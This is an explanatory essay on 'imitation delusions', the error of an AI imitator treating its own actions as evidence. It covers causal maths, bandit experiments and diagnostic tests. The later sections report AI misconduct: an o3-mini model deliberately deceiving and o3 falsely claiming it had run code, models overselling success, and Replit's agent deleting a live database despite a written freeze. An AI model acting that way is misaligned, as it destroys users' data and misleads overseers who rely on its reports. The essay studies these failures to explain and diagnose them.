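# Will market pressure fix imitation delusions in AI?

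## How an imitator comes to believe its own guesses

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act from records of an expert at work. Engineers use it for robots and self-driving cars, and language models also start out this way, by learning to continue text that people wrote. Experts often know things that the records leave out, so an imitator has to guess. Once it has acted on a guess, the action looks the same in its history as an informed expert's action, and the imitator can mistake it for evidence that the guess was right. This error of treating an action that the system generated itself as evidence about facts it never observed is called an imitation delusion. Researchers also call it self-delusion or auto-suggestive delusion.

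One view is that market pressure, meaning the incentives that customers, competitors, liability and reputation give a developer to change a product, will fix this error as it fixes other product flaws. A system that mistakes its guesses for knowledge botches tasks and disappoints paying customers, so on this view even a developer who cares only about sales would fix it. One remedy is on-policy training, which is further training on situations that the model's own actions produce, with the real outcome or an expert's correction as the signal. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) proved for simplified decision problems that repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions removes the delusion, and argued that this is one way such training makes models more capable.

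Another view is that the error leaves a lasting hazard where mistakes do the most harm. Customers and developers see common situations over and over and rare ones hardly at all. A system may keep acting on guesses off-distribution, meaning in situations unlike those in its training data, and Leo Gao warned in the essay *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021) that it does so without any outward sign. Safety in such situations depends on calibration, the agreement between how confident a system is and how often it is right, and on abstention, which means declining to answer or act, or asking first, when confidence is too low. A system that lacks both may take an unsanctioned action, one that the people responsible for it did not authorise, based on a fact it made up.

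### Copying an expert who knows more

Behaviour cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning. A developer trains a model to predict what a demonstrator did, then lets it act on those predictions. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the training as supervised learning of a mapping from observed states to the expert's action. Training minimises the sum of −log π(a | s) over all recorded pairs of a state s and an action a, where π(a | s) is the probability the model gives to a in s. The sum includes no measure of whether the action turned out well.

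Language models fit the description. In the first phase of training, they learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of human writing. They then produce text by drawing tokens from their own predictions. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls imitation learning the dominant paradigm for understanding how language models learn.

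Behaviour cloning assumes that the student sees enough to act as the teacher does. According to *RAIL* (2026), a study of students who see less than their teachers, this assumption often fails because the teacher relies on information that the student lacks. A hidden variable is information that the teacher acted on but that is missing from the record the student learns from.

*Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an icy road. Human drivers who have heard the weather forecast slow down on icy days, even where the ice is invisible. A self-driving car learns from their driving but never hears the forecast. At first it can only reproduce a mixture of the drivers' habits, fast on some days and slow on others. This is ordinary ignorance, and it makes the car drive worse. The delusion begins when the car treats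 its own recent speed as evidence about the road. In the training records, fast driving went together with dry roads, so a car that has been driving fast will infer that ice is unlikely, even though it chose its speed without knowing whether there was ice.

A designer could prevent this by withholding the car's history from it, but that would also remove useful evidence, such as a skid a minute ago that suggests ice. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) write in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* that the imitator needs the past to work out the hidden variable, but the same past can lead it to repeat whatever it did first. They report that engineers had run into this repetition in steering, braking and acceleration well before anyone connected it to causal reasoning in language models.

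### The prize and the frog

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021), a report from the AI company DeepMind, gives a simple example of the error. One box holds a prize and another holds a frog, and the two arrangements are equally likely. θ is the box that holds the prize, a is the box that somebody opens and o is what comes out. The expert knows θ and always opens the right box, so P(a | θ) is 1 when a = θ and 0 otherwise. The model learns from records that include the expert's choices and their outcomes but not θ.

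As a forecaster of the expert, the model does as well as anyone could. Before the choice it gives each box a probability of 1/2. Suppose the expert then opens box 1. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2) = 1,

and a prize follows with certainty. This is correct: an expert who knew of a frog in box 1 would have opened the other one.

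Suppose the model now takes the expert's place. It isn't given θ, so it samples a box from its own prediction, which amounts to tossing a coin. If it gets box 1 and its calculation treats this choice like one of the expert's, the same arithmetic gives P(prize | a) = 1, although the real probability is one half. If it had sampled box 2, the calculation would have placed the prize there with equal certainty.

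The mistake lies in conditioning on the choice. Conditioning treats an action as evidence about its causes, which is right for the expert, whose knowledge of θ caused the choice. Intervening, written do(a), treats the action as set from outside and so as no such evidence. A coin toss leaves the contents of the boxes as uncertain as before, so P(θ | do(a)) stays at 1/2 and

P(prize | do(a)) = 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2.

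The difference comes down to a single term of Bayes' rule. Once the box is open, the two ways of revising the probability of θ are as follows, where ∝ means "proportional to":

Conditioning: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

Intervening: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The factor P(a | θ), the probability that an informed expert would have made this choice, drops out, leaving the starting probability and the evidence from the outcome. As Ortega and colleagues put it, "one cannot learn from one's own actions, but only from their effects".

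If box 1 turns out to contain the frog, the intervening calculation correctly moves all its probability to box 2. The conditioning calculation breaks down. The frog rules out a prize in box 1 and the choice has already ruled out a prize in box 2, so the formula divides zero by zero. The model gave this outcome zero probability and has no hypothesis left to explain it.

Deleting the factor is correct only because the contents of the boxes came before the choice. If opening a box determined what was inside, the choice would be real information about the contents, and conditioning on it would be right. So the fix requires some knowledge of what causes what, which records alone do not provide. The model in the example already predicts the expert perfectly, and Ortega and colleagues note that the bias persists however powerful the model is and however much data it has. Douglas and colleagues make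 the same point with a stock trader who buys before every rise and sells before every fall. Every trade in the record makes a profit, and a model trained on it will trade at random while forecasting a profit every time.

The principle is older than today's language models. *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (Ortega and Braun, 2008; published in a journal in 2010) introduces it through a statistician modelling a series of numbers. She observes the first number, revises her model, and draws a second number from it as a prediction. She would never feed that number back in as data, because it only reflects what she already assumed. But then the source of the series waits for her number and produces a third that depends on it. Her calculation now has to include the second number to make sense of the third, without counting the second as evidence in its own right. Ortega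 and Braun do this by treating past actions, such as her simulated number, as interventions, "dropping the evidence they provide". Their 2009 paper, *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions*, states the resulting rule with one term for each past observation and none for past actions.

### Why feedback does not always help

When an imitator acts many times, the results might correct its mistaken beliefs. Ortega and colleagues tested this on a five-armed bandit, an imaginary slot machine with five levers, or arms. The best arm pays out with probability 0.75, and each of the others with probability 0.25. The expert knows which arm is best but plays a little carelessly, choosing it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The imitator has an exact model of the machine and the expert, except that it doesn't know which arm is best.

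The result of a pull is real evidence about the arm. A payout triples the odds that the pulled arm, rather than any given rival, is the best (0.75/0.25), and a blank cuts those odds to a third. An imitator that also conditions on its own pull, as though the expert had chosen the arm, multiplies the odds by a further 0.6/0.1 = 6. After a blank, the combined factor is 6 × 1/3 = 2, so the imitator rates the arm more highly after a failed pull than before it.

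| Probability that the arm just pulled is the best (20% beforehand) | Conditioning | Intervening |
|---|---|---|
| After a payout | 82% | 43% |
| After a blank | 33% | 8% |

On a wrong arm three pulls in four pay nothing, and the conditioning imitator scores each of them in the arm's favour.

Ortega and colleagues show three runs of twenty rounds each for conditioning and for intervening, and arm 1 is the best arm in all of them. One conditioning run pulled arm 3 nineteen times and collected five payouts. Another pulled arm 2 fourteen times, and the third settled on arm 1 by luck. All three runs with intervening tried more arms early and finished mostly on arm 1.

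Six short runs illustrate the point more than they prove it, and the imitator in them followed a hand-written formula. Vuorio and colleagues tested whether networks trained in the ordinary way make the same error. They ran the same bandit with neural networks that had a memory of past rounds, using episodes of 100 steps and ten independent repetitions. The networks came very close to the exact conditioning calculation, and they did much worse than the expert when they had to choose arms themselves. A shortage of data cannot explain this result, because the researchers generated fresh expert play for every training update. The networks matched the calculation just as closely on records of the expert's own play, where conditioning is correct, so a developer who tested only on such records would have seen no fault.

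The same problem appeared in three simulated control tasks. In one, the imitator had to land a spacecraft without knowing whether the controls for its left and right engines were swapped. In all three, plain behaviour cloning did far worse than an otherwise identical imitator trained with access to the hidden variable. Vuorio and colleagues concede that these are limited domains.

More experience does not fix the problem. Swamy and colleagues ran a five-armed bandit of the same kind for 2,000 steps and averaged the results over 100 trials. In the settings where the conditioning imitator failed, it picked an arm at random in the first round and stayed with it to the end, so its success rate was one in five. It did this even though most of the roughly 2,000 results it had seen by the end were evidence for a different arm.

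### When the model reads its own words

A language model predicts each token from its context, the running text of the conversation so far. That text contains both the user's words and the model's own, and a plain sequence predictor treats them all as symbols written by somebody. Ortega and colleagues trace the consequence through four words, where the user types the first and third, the model supplies the second, and the model then has to predict the fourth. Let θ stand for whatever the people who wrote the training text knew or intended but did not write down. To predict the fourth word well, the model must implicitly estimate θ from the earlier ones. The ordinary calculation of that estimate includes a factor for how likely an author in situation θ would have been to write the second word. As with the boxes, this factor should drop out because the model wrote that word itself, but a model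 that only predicts text leaves it in.

Nobody can delete it from the model, either. A language model learns the finished prediction, without separate terms for θ and for authors' choices, and researchers could not list what θ contains. Ortega and colleagues therefore propose a change in training, which they call counterfactual teaching.

Douglas and colleagues give the example of a model that is asked who wrote a certain research paper. The model is unsure and produces the name "Maxwell" more or less at random. From the next token on, the context contains a statement that Maxwell is the author. In the training data, people who wrote such sentences had mostly looked at the paper, so the statement is good evidence by the standards of that data, and the model goes on to elaborate on Maxwell. Ortega and colleagues add that if a model's output joins the text it is later retrained on, the new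 training will confirm its delusions.

Their own illustration was an imagined chat with a fast-food assistant that keeps returning to cheeseburgers after the customer has said twice that the menu is tacos. Later measurements on real models partly support the argument. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) devised questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then defended it with a false claim. When questioned separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 87%. The models could mostly recognize the false claims, but still made them after giving a wrong answer.

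*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) isolated the role of authorship more sharply by placing an identical error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply and comparing how often the model still reached the right answer. For 14 open-source models that do not reason at length before answering, the success rate was on average 64.5% lower, in relative terms, when the error was in the model's own reply. Tsui attributes this to the examples on which developers fine-tune such models, which almost never show a writer stopping to correct himself, so a model that imitates them does not correct itself either. Many of the planted errors were arithmetic slips that involved no hidden fact, so the experiment supports the claim that models give their own words undue credit but provides little evidence about why. The effect was also smaller for mistakes that models had made unprompted. They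 caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of these when the same text came from outside.

Models that reason before they answer seem less exposed. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, had models keep a running total over many turns and planted errors in the record of their earlier answers. The more errors the record contained, the worse the models did at turn 100. For a text predictor, a history full of mistakes is evidence that the author makes mistakes. Larger models were no better protected, but recent "thinking" models, which write out intermediate steps first, were unaffected. However, *Contextual Drag* (2026) found that on the Game of 24, a number puzzle, a faulty draft generally still pulled new attempts off course even when the model had correctly judged the draft to be wrong. The Nemotron models were a partial exception.

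### When the error is small and when it is large

The delusion requires a hidden variable. If the model can see which box holds the prize, conditioning and intervening give the same answer, because its choice adds no information about the box. The answers are also approximately the same when observations are rich enough to reveal the hidden variable indirectly, which Ortega and colleagues expect in many practical domains. For example, when a model answers a question about authorship with the paper's title page in its context, its own earlier words add little evidence. The two calculations differ greatly when observations are uninformative or ambiguous and the model cannot collect better ones.

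Vuorio and colleagues explain that the size of the error depends on how much of the apparent evidence about the hidden variable comes from the world's responses and how much from the expert's behaviour. The error is large when the expert's behaviour is perfectly consistent and the world's responses are noisy. It is also large when the hidden variable shapes everything the expert does but affects the consequences only in some places. On the icy road, for example, the drivers slow down for the whole journey, but the ice may lie on a single bend.

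More reliable experts produce more deluded imitators. In the bandit above, the expert's consistency gives each pull a false weight of 6, against a true weight of 3 for the payout. If the expert had found the best arm only three times in ten, the false weight would have been about 1.7, and a blank would have counted against the arm, as it should. Swamy and colleagues observed the same tendency: as they made the expert more error-prone, the conditioning imitator matched the expert's results over a wider range of conditions, though an error-prone expert also sets a lower standard to match.

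They also found that a slight change in the feedback noise or the expert's reliability could turn an imitator that eventually played as well as the expert into one that never left its first arm. In a bandit, a researcher can vary both quantities and map where imitation starts to fail. Nobody can write down the hidden variables for a language model, so there is no such map to consult before the model goes into use.

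## Telling this defect apart from other errors

An imitation delusion is only one of many reasons AI systems give confident wrong answers. Each reason calls for a different fix, so anyone checking whether a developer has trained the delusion away needs a way to tell it apart from the others.

### Who made the choice?

The test compares a model's confidence after its own guess with its confidence after the same move by someone who knew more.

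Telling this defect apart from other errors begins with a list of what the demonstrators knew and the record omits. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, give the example of a model that learns to price airline tickets from past prices. The airline's experts know about seasonal patterns and outside events that the data leave out, so these belong on the list. Fluctuating operating costs also affected the recorded prices, but they stay off the list because the experts did not know them when they set their profit margins. These fluctuations cause a separate fault, in which the imitator copies random disturbances as if they were part of the experts' method.

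A tester can also look for differences between what the demonstrator and the imitator can sense. In *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022), a driver can hear car horns while the imitator learns from purely visual data. Nobody can list every such difference for a language model, so a tester has to pick particular facts to check.

Next, the tester lets the model act without the missing information and asks how likely it is to succeed. Suppose most of the high fares in the records were for flights to big events, and these flights nearly always sold out. The model now sets a high fare without information about events and gives a 99% probability that the flight will sell out, but only half of the flights it prices this way sell out. This gap shows that the model is overconfident but doesn't identify the cause.

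The tester then shows the model the same fare for the same flight, this time set by an expert who had seen the events calendar, so 99% is a reasonable forecast. A model that keeps track of who chose the fare gives 99% for the expert's fare and 50% for its own. A deluded model gives 99% for both, because it treats its own fare as if an expert had chosen it.

The test needs a control to tell this defect apart from optimism about every flight. The tester asks the model how likely it is that there is an event at the destination, once before it sets a fare and again straight afterwards, before anyone buys a ticket. Setting a fare cannot cause an event, so the answer should stay the same. If it rises, the model has treated its own fare as evidence. A model that is optimistic about every flight would give the same figure both times.

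Ten trials are usually enough to tell a true success rate of 50% from one of 99%. Two or more failures would occur in fewer than 1 in 200 such tests if the true rate were 99%, but in about 99 in 100 if it were 50%. Telling 99% from 99.9% takes closer to a thousand trials.

A plain sequence predictor is bound to fail because its input doesn't show who chose the fare, so it must make the same forecast in both cases. Ortega and colleagues recommend treating a symbol and its intervened version, x and do(x), as entirely different symbols. This gives the model much more to learn. Three binary symbols can form 8 histories, but 64 if each symbol is also marked with who produced it, and the model must learn the right forecast for every one. Ortega and colleagues compare this to the brain, which sends the senses a copy of each motor command so that the body's own movements are not mistaken for outside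 events. Researchers suspect that this is why people cannot tickle themselves.

### Measuring the gap

The delusion measure puts a number on the difference between what a model forecasts and what happens. It is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. With P(o) for the true probability of an outcome o and Q(o) for the model's forecast,

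D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(o) × ln [P(o) / Q(o)],

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes. The unit is the nat, which belongs to the natural logarithm as the bit belongs to the logarithm with base 2. For the airline model, with a true success rate of 50% and a forecast of 99%,

D = 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.99) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.01) ≈ −0.342 + 1.956 ≈ 1.61 nats.

Put another way, the model gave the things that happened about a fifth of the probability they deserved, taking a geometric average.

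| Forecast of success when the true rate is 50% | Delusion measure (nats) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.02 |
| 90% | 0.51 |
| 99% | 1.61 |
| 99.9% | 2.76 |

The measure rises without limit as the forecast approaches certainty, but only with P and Q in this order. If they were swapped, the result could never exceed 0.69 nats in this example, however sure the model was.

Douglas and colleagues use two versions of the measure. Their formal definition compares the actions that someone who sees the hidden state would take with those the predictor takes without seeing it. In their experiment, they compared forecasts of the outcome with the truth, as above. The outcome version is better for diagnosis because the action version counts ignorance as delusion. A model that tosses a coin between two boxes scores 0.69 nats on the action version even if it correctly puts its chance of a prize at one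 half.

Overconfidence from any source affects even the outcome version. It becomes evidence of a delusion when the tester computes it separately for the expert's choices and for the model's own, and finds it near zero for the expert's and large for the model's.

Accuracy alone does not distinguish this defect from other errors. In the example of the prize and the frog, a deluded model and one that treats its choice as a guess both open the right box half the time, which is the best anyone could do without seeing inside. They would differ if offered a look inside before the final choice, because a deluded model that has settled on a box would treat looking as uninformative. When Douglas and colleagues retrained a model on its own attempts to open a simulated padlock, the delusion measure fell from 1.39 to 0.18, while accuracy rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%. A developer who watched only accuracy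 would have concluded that the retraining did almost nothing. A delusion can lower the score over many rounds, as it did in the bandit, but so can almost any other fault.

### Causal confusion

A policy suffers from causal confusion when it responds to something that merely accompanies the expert's action instead of to what prompted the action. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The model learns to brake only when the light is on. On the road, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the car fails to brake for a pedestrian. An identical network trained on the same images with the dashboard masked drives well.

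The sign that distinguishes this defect from other errors is that extra information makes the system worse. De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in a realistic driving game that compared a model that could see the car's recent path with one that could not. The model with the history was better at predicting recorded driving, but when it drove, it covered little more than half the distance the other did and had about twice as many collisions, though the number of collisions varied widely. De Haan's team found the same pattern in the video game Pong. When they printed the player's previous move on the screen, prediction improved and play got worse. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this tendency to repeat the previous action the copycat problem and says it is widespread. Researchers are still working on it. *GABRIL* (2025),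 for example, tries to steer the model towards the right parts of the image using data on where the human expert looked.

A copycat and a deluded imitator can look the same from the outside, because both repeat themselves and do well on recordings of the expert. The car with the brake light was a copycat. It had everything it needed in view, including the pedestrian, but relied on the wrong part of the picture. A deluded imitator lacks a fact it needs, and it can't get that fact by attending to the right part of the picture.

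The two faults also call for different interventions. For the car, the useful question is what a driver would do if somebody else switched the light on. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) writes the answer as

P(Brake = 1 | do(BrakeLight = 1)) = P(Brake = 1),

meaning that the light makes no difference to whether the driver brakes. The intervention here is on something the model observes, not on the model's own action as in the correction for a delusion.

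Hiding the suspected cue can help test for causal confusion, but it doesn't rule out a delusion, because hiding an imitator's past actions can also relieve a delusion by removing the false evidence. A better test is to train a copy of the model with access to the hidden variable, as Vuorio and colleagues did in their control tasks. This removes a delusion, but it would not help a car that brakes in response to the dashboard light, because that car isn't missing any information.

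Specialists differ on how closely delusion is related to other errors. Ortega and colleagues state in a footnote that self-delusion is unrelated to "observational confounding", though they do not cite de Haan and colleagues' paper for that term. Shao and colleagues treat delusion and causal confusion as special cases of a single mathematical framework with hidden causes, but stress that studies of causal confusion implicitly assume that the hidden factor is somewhere in the observations. A shared framework is useful for designing algorithms, but one can still tell the two errors apart in a particular system by checking whether the needed fact was in the input.

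### Compounding error and plain ignorance

Compounding error occurs when an imitator makes a small mistake that leads to a situation the expert never got into, where it has nothing to copy and can make a larger mistake. The standard remedy is DAgger, an algorithm that collects the expert's choice of action in the situations the imitator has reached. Ortega and colleagues note that DAgger's advantage over plain imitation shrinks as the model gets better at predicting the expert, whereas a delusion remains even when the prediction is perfect.

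The simplest way to tell this delusion from compounding error is to start the system in a familiar situation and check its forecast right after its first action. Compounding error requires an earlier mistake, but the delusion in the box example is complete as soon as the model chooses a box, before anyone opens it.

Shao and colleagues derive a bound that separates the sources of loss. Over T steps, the imitator's total reward falls short of the expert's by at most an amount proportional to T² × (ε + δ), where ε is the error left over from learning and δ reflects how much of the expert's private information the imitator cannot recover from the history. Better learning reduces ε but not δ. Since the bound is only an upper limit, it cannot show how much a given system loses.

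A system with a large δ may be ignorant rather than deluded. If an airline model forecasts a 50% chance that each flight will sell out, and half of them do, it prices the flights badly but has a delusion measure of zero. Its forecast will also rise when it is told that an informed expert chose the fare. The model needs the events calendar, but it reasons correctly without one.

### Overselling and deception

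A delusion is an error in what a model infers, but a model can also infer correctly and report something else. If developers reward a model for answers that look complete, and the people or programs that grade it cannot check the work, it can learn to claim success whatever happened. This overselling does not require a hidden variable. For example, a model may report that its program works while the failed test is still in its context. An imitation delusion cannot explain that report, because the model has access to the relevant fact. Timing can also help distinguish the two, since an imitation delusion can already be present after the first phase of training, before any reward has shaped the model.

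Deception is narrower, since it requires the model to state something it takes to be false. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used models that lie in this way to compare methods for detecting lies and making models honest. The most effective methods included prompts that encourage honesty and further training on general examples that discourage deception. Such prompts could also help distinguish deception from delusion. If a model drops a false claim when asked to be honest, it probably had the correct information available. A deluded model should repeat the claim, because it would be honestly reporting a mistaken inference.

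A model's written reasoning can provide more direct evidence. Halstead and Westover studied how o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, responds to requests beyond its abilities, which models sometimes claim to have completed. They write that when a model does not show its reasoning, the cause of such a claim might be hallucination, a bias towards pleasing the user, or deliberate deception. Certain difficult requests frequently led o3-mini to write reasoning that revealed an intention to deceive. If a model writes "I cannot do this" in its reasoning and then claims to have done it, it is not deluded about whether the work took place. The absence of such a note is much weaker evidence, because a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its answer.

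### The lost files and the code that never ran

The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* records a case from 21 July 2025 that could be mistaken for an imitation delusion. Gemini CLI is a coding assistant that runs commands on the user's computer. Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, reported that the assistant failed to create a folder, then tried to move his files into it one by one as if it existed. According to Slashdot, each file took the missing folder's name and overwrote the previous file, so only the last one survived.

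Part of this fits the defect. Programmers usually know that a folder exists when they move files into it, so a move command in their records is good evidence that the folder exists. A model that treated its own move commands as the same kind of evidence would assign a higher probability to the folder existing after each move, even though the moves were destroying the files.

The failed attempt to create the folder fits less well. Such a command normally creates the folder, so expecting to find one afterwards is a prediction about the command's effect, and usually a correct one. The assistant's mistake was not checking. Gupta, whose analysis is covered in WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025), blames the lack of a "read-after-write" check, which means looking at the disk to confirm that the folder was there. A fixed script, which nobody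 would call deluded, would have lost the same files if it had run the same commands without that check.

Gemini's apology does not help to decide between these explanations. According to the apology, the command had "likely failed silently" and the files had gone to an unknown location, which is hard to reconcile with Gupta's account of files overwriting one another. A commenter in the forum thread *Another AI fail* also objected that the explanation made no sense. If the command failed silently, there was no error message for the assistant to misread. If it printed an error that the assistant took for success, the assistant misread the evidence, which is different from having a delusion.

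Replaying the session could settle the question. At each move, a tester would ask how likely it is that the folder exists, once with the commands presented as the assistant's own and once with them presented as those of an engineer who had just looked at the disk. A probability that climbed with each of the assistant's own moves would suggest a delusion. If it was high from the start and stayed level, the missing check would be enough to explain the loss. Without a replay, the missing check is the better explanation because it accounts for the damage with fewer assumptions.

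OpenAI's o3 is harder to classify. Transluce, an AI research organisation, reported in 2025 that o3 claimed to have run code when it had not. The cause could be the same as with the guessed author "Maxwell", since people who write that they ran a program have mostly done so. But rewarding answers that look complete would produce the same claim, and so would the kind of deception that Halstead and Westover found in o3-mini. A count of false claims cannot separate these causes. In its safety report for o3, OpenAI found that the model tended to make more claims overall than its predecessor o1, both accurate and false.

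To tell them apart, a tester could show o3 a transcript in which another assistant that also cannot run code makes the same claim. If o3 accepts that claim too, it is probably treating the claim as evidence that code ran. If it rejects the other assistant's claim but defends its own, it can evidently work out that no code ran. The tester would then ask o3 to be honest about its own claim and see whether o3 withdraws it.

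## What the defect does when stakes are high and the situation is new

A model that invents the author of a paper wastes a reader's time. If it invents a permission, it can destroy records that a company needs. The view that imitation delusions pose a lasting hazard rests on cases like the second, where the stakes are high, the situation is unfamiliar and nobody notices the error in time.

### Guessing at a permission

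Gao's argument starts from how often an expert asks questions. People who know a lot about a job seldom need to ask. A model that copies them asks as seldom as they did, although it knows less and should ask more. When it doesn't ask, it still has to act, and the expert's choice of action a depended on a fact h that the model lacks. The model can only average over the possibilities:

P(a) = Σ P(a | h) × P(h),

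where P(h) is the probability the model gives to each version of the fact. Gao points out that drawing an action from this average gives the same result as picking a version of the fact at random and then acting like an expert who had observed it. The model need not go through these two steps internally. It behaves as if it did, and with an informed expert's confidence.

Suppose a firm's engineers receive requests to delete database tables, and they delete a table only after a manager approves by phone. The manager approves 20% of requests, and nobody records the calls. A model learns from the log of requests and actions, but nothing in a request predicts whether the manager will approve it. The model therefore deletes tables in 20% of cases, regardless of whether the manager approves. In 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of all cases, it deletes a table without approval.

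Each of these deletions comes with certainty that the manager approved. In the log, deletion always followed approval, so a model that conditions on its own action calculates

P(approved | deleted) = (1 × 0.2) / (1 × 0.2 + 0 × 0.8) = 1,

when the real probability is still 20%.

Missing information alone is enough to produce the 16%, because any system that copies the engineers' habits without access to the calls will delete the wrong tables, even if it treats each deletion as a guess. The delusion causes harm after the deletion. Suppose the engineers always erase the backup after an approved deletion. A model that is certain of approval will erase it too, which makes permanent a mistake that someone could have undone in minutes. A model that put the chance of approval at 20% would have good reason to keep the backup and check with the manager.

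The model in this example never learns to check, because the log it learns from doesn't include the calls. The failure is also hard for a reviewer to notice, because the model and the engineers both delete in 20% of cases, and each of the model's log entries looks like an approved deletion.

Now suppose the firm declares a freeze, when almost nobody may change anything, and approvals fall to 2%. If nothing in the model's input reveals the freeze, the model behaves as it did before.

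| | Ordinary period | Freeze |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which the manager approves | 20% | 2% |
| Cases in which the engineers delete | 20% | 2% |
| Cases in which the model deletes | 20% | 20% |
| Cases in which the model deletes without approval | 16% | 19.6% |
| Model's probability of approval after it deletes | 100% | 100% |
| True probability of approval | 20% | 2% |

During a freeze, the model keeps guessing as it did before instead of adapting as the engineers do, so unapproved deletions become only a little more common. But a firm declares a freeze when changes would do unusual harm, so each of these deletions is likely to do more damage.

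In theory, a developer could prevent this by giving the model every fact that the experts had. Gao considers this impractical because people leave so much unsaid, and if the developer forgets something, the model gives no sign that anything is missing. Gao also extends the argument to systems that have all the facts but are worse at reasoning from them. A model that is worse at mental arithmetic than the people it copies will use a calculator as rarely as they did. Similarly, a model that is worse than an engineer at working out which programs depend on a table will check as rarely as the engineer did.

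### Are rare and costly cases really the worst?

On ordinary tasks, a model often gets evidence from the world, such as a program failing to run or a customer complaining. But a database looks the same whether or not the manager has phoned to give approval, so the model has little except its own behaviour to infer approval from.

As with the slot machine, that behaviour is more misleading when the experts are more consistent. Suppose the engineers always restart a server with the manager's approval and half the time without it. If the manager approves 20% of cases, conditioning on a restart raises the probability of approval from 20% to 33%. If the engineers always delete a table with approval but only 1% of the time without it, conditioning on a deletion raises the probability to 96%. People tend to have the strictest rules for the most dangerous acts, so the false evidence tends to be strongest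 for those acts.

Experts are careful in dangerous situations, and a model that copies them can be careful in the same cases if it can see what made them cautious, such as the word "payroll" in a table's name, but not if their caution depended on a phone call. The engineers do nothing when they lack approval, and the model learns from the log to hold back 80% of the time, just as they did. But it can't tell which cases lacked approval, so it still deletes in a fifth of the cases where it should have held back.

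Permissions are often hidden in this way. People give them in conversations or through standing arrangements, and a new situation can change who may do what without changing the wording of a request. But many organisations document dangerous decisions more carefully than routine ones. If every deletion request includes the manager's written decision, a model can read it instead of guessing.

Developers can also try to detect unfamiliar situations, for example with software that flags requests unlike those in the training records. This could catch a freeze announced in writing, but it would miss one announced by phone, because the requests would look the same as before.

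Even a warning that works corrects only part of the error. Suppose the model learns of the freeze and correctly puts the chance of approval at 2%. Suppose also that the engineers still delete in 1% of the cases without approval. A model that copies them now deletes in about 3% of cases instead of about 20%, which prevents most of the damage. But after each deletion it calculates

P(approved | deleted) = 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 67%,

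although the real probability is 2%. The warning makes deletions rarer, but the model remains far too confident after each one.

Irreversible acts are a further reason for concern. An imitator that pulls the wrong lever on a slot machine can try another, even if the delusion often stops it from learning much, but one that deletes the only copy of a file can't try again. In *Remediation*, an essay on recovering from AI agents' mistakes, Vanlightly gives the example of an email that the wrong person has already read. He also doubts that an agent with a mistaken picture of the world can repair the damage, and cites the Gemini CLI case.

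The reply is to put the permission check outside the model. In the example, the database could reject every deletion that lacks a code from the manager. The 16% of unapproved deletions would then fail, even if the model assigned a high probability to approval. Vanlightly also recommends making more actions reversible, for example with read-only backups and storage that keeps every earlier version of the data.

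This reply is the most convincing because it does not depend on what the model infers. But it still depends on people to foresee the dangerous act, put a barrier in front of it, and make sure the barrier works, even against a system that may look for a way around it.

Three sets of incidents show what has happened so far. In each, it matters whether the system held a false belief about what it was allowed to do, or knew it lacked permission and went ahead. None of them isolates the effect of imitation, because developers had also trained these systems by reinforcement, which rewards successful results. Reinforcement can reduce a model's misplaced confidence, but it can also teach a model to pursue a goal beyond the limits people set.

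### Replit's deleted database

Replit sells an AI agent that builds software from plain-language instructions. In July 2025, the agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software businesses, who was trying out the product (Fortune, 2025). The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze and told the agent to make "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*.

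This closely resembles the constructed example, except that Lemkin had put the freeze in writing, so the agent did not need to guess whether a general ban was in force. It could still have inferred from its own commands that someone had made an exception, since engineers who run such commands during a freeze usually have permission, but no public evidence shows that it did.

The main evidence about the agent's reasoning at the time is what it wrote when Lemkin questioned it afterwards, and this evidence is weak. The agent admitted running commands without permission and said it had "panicked instead of thinking", which, taken at face value, means it knew about the rule and broke it. But Lemkin's question already stated that the agent had deleted the database without permission during a freeze, and a language model can produce a fitting apology to such a question whatever happened earlier.

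The agent may have been mistaken about the data rather than about permission. Fortune reports that it blamed its panic on empty query results, meaning that its searches of the database had returned no records. These results could have misled it into concluding that the database was empty and that deleting it would do no harm. The published accounts don't establish whether this happened.

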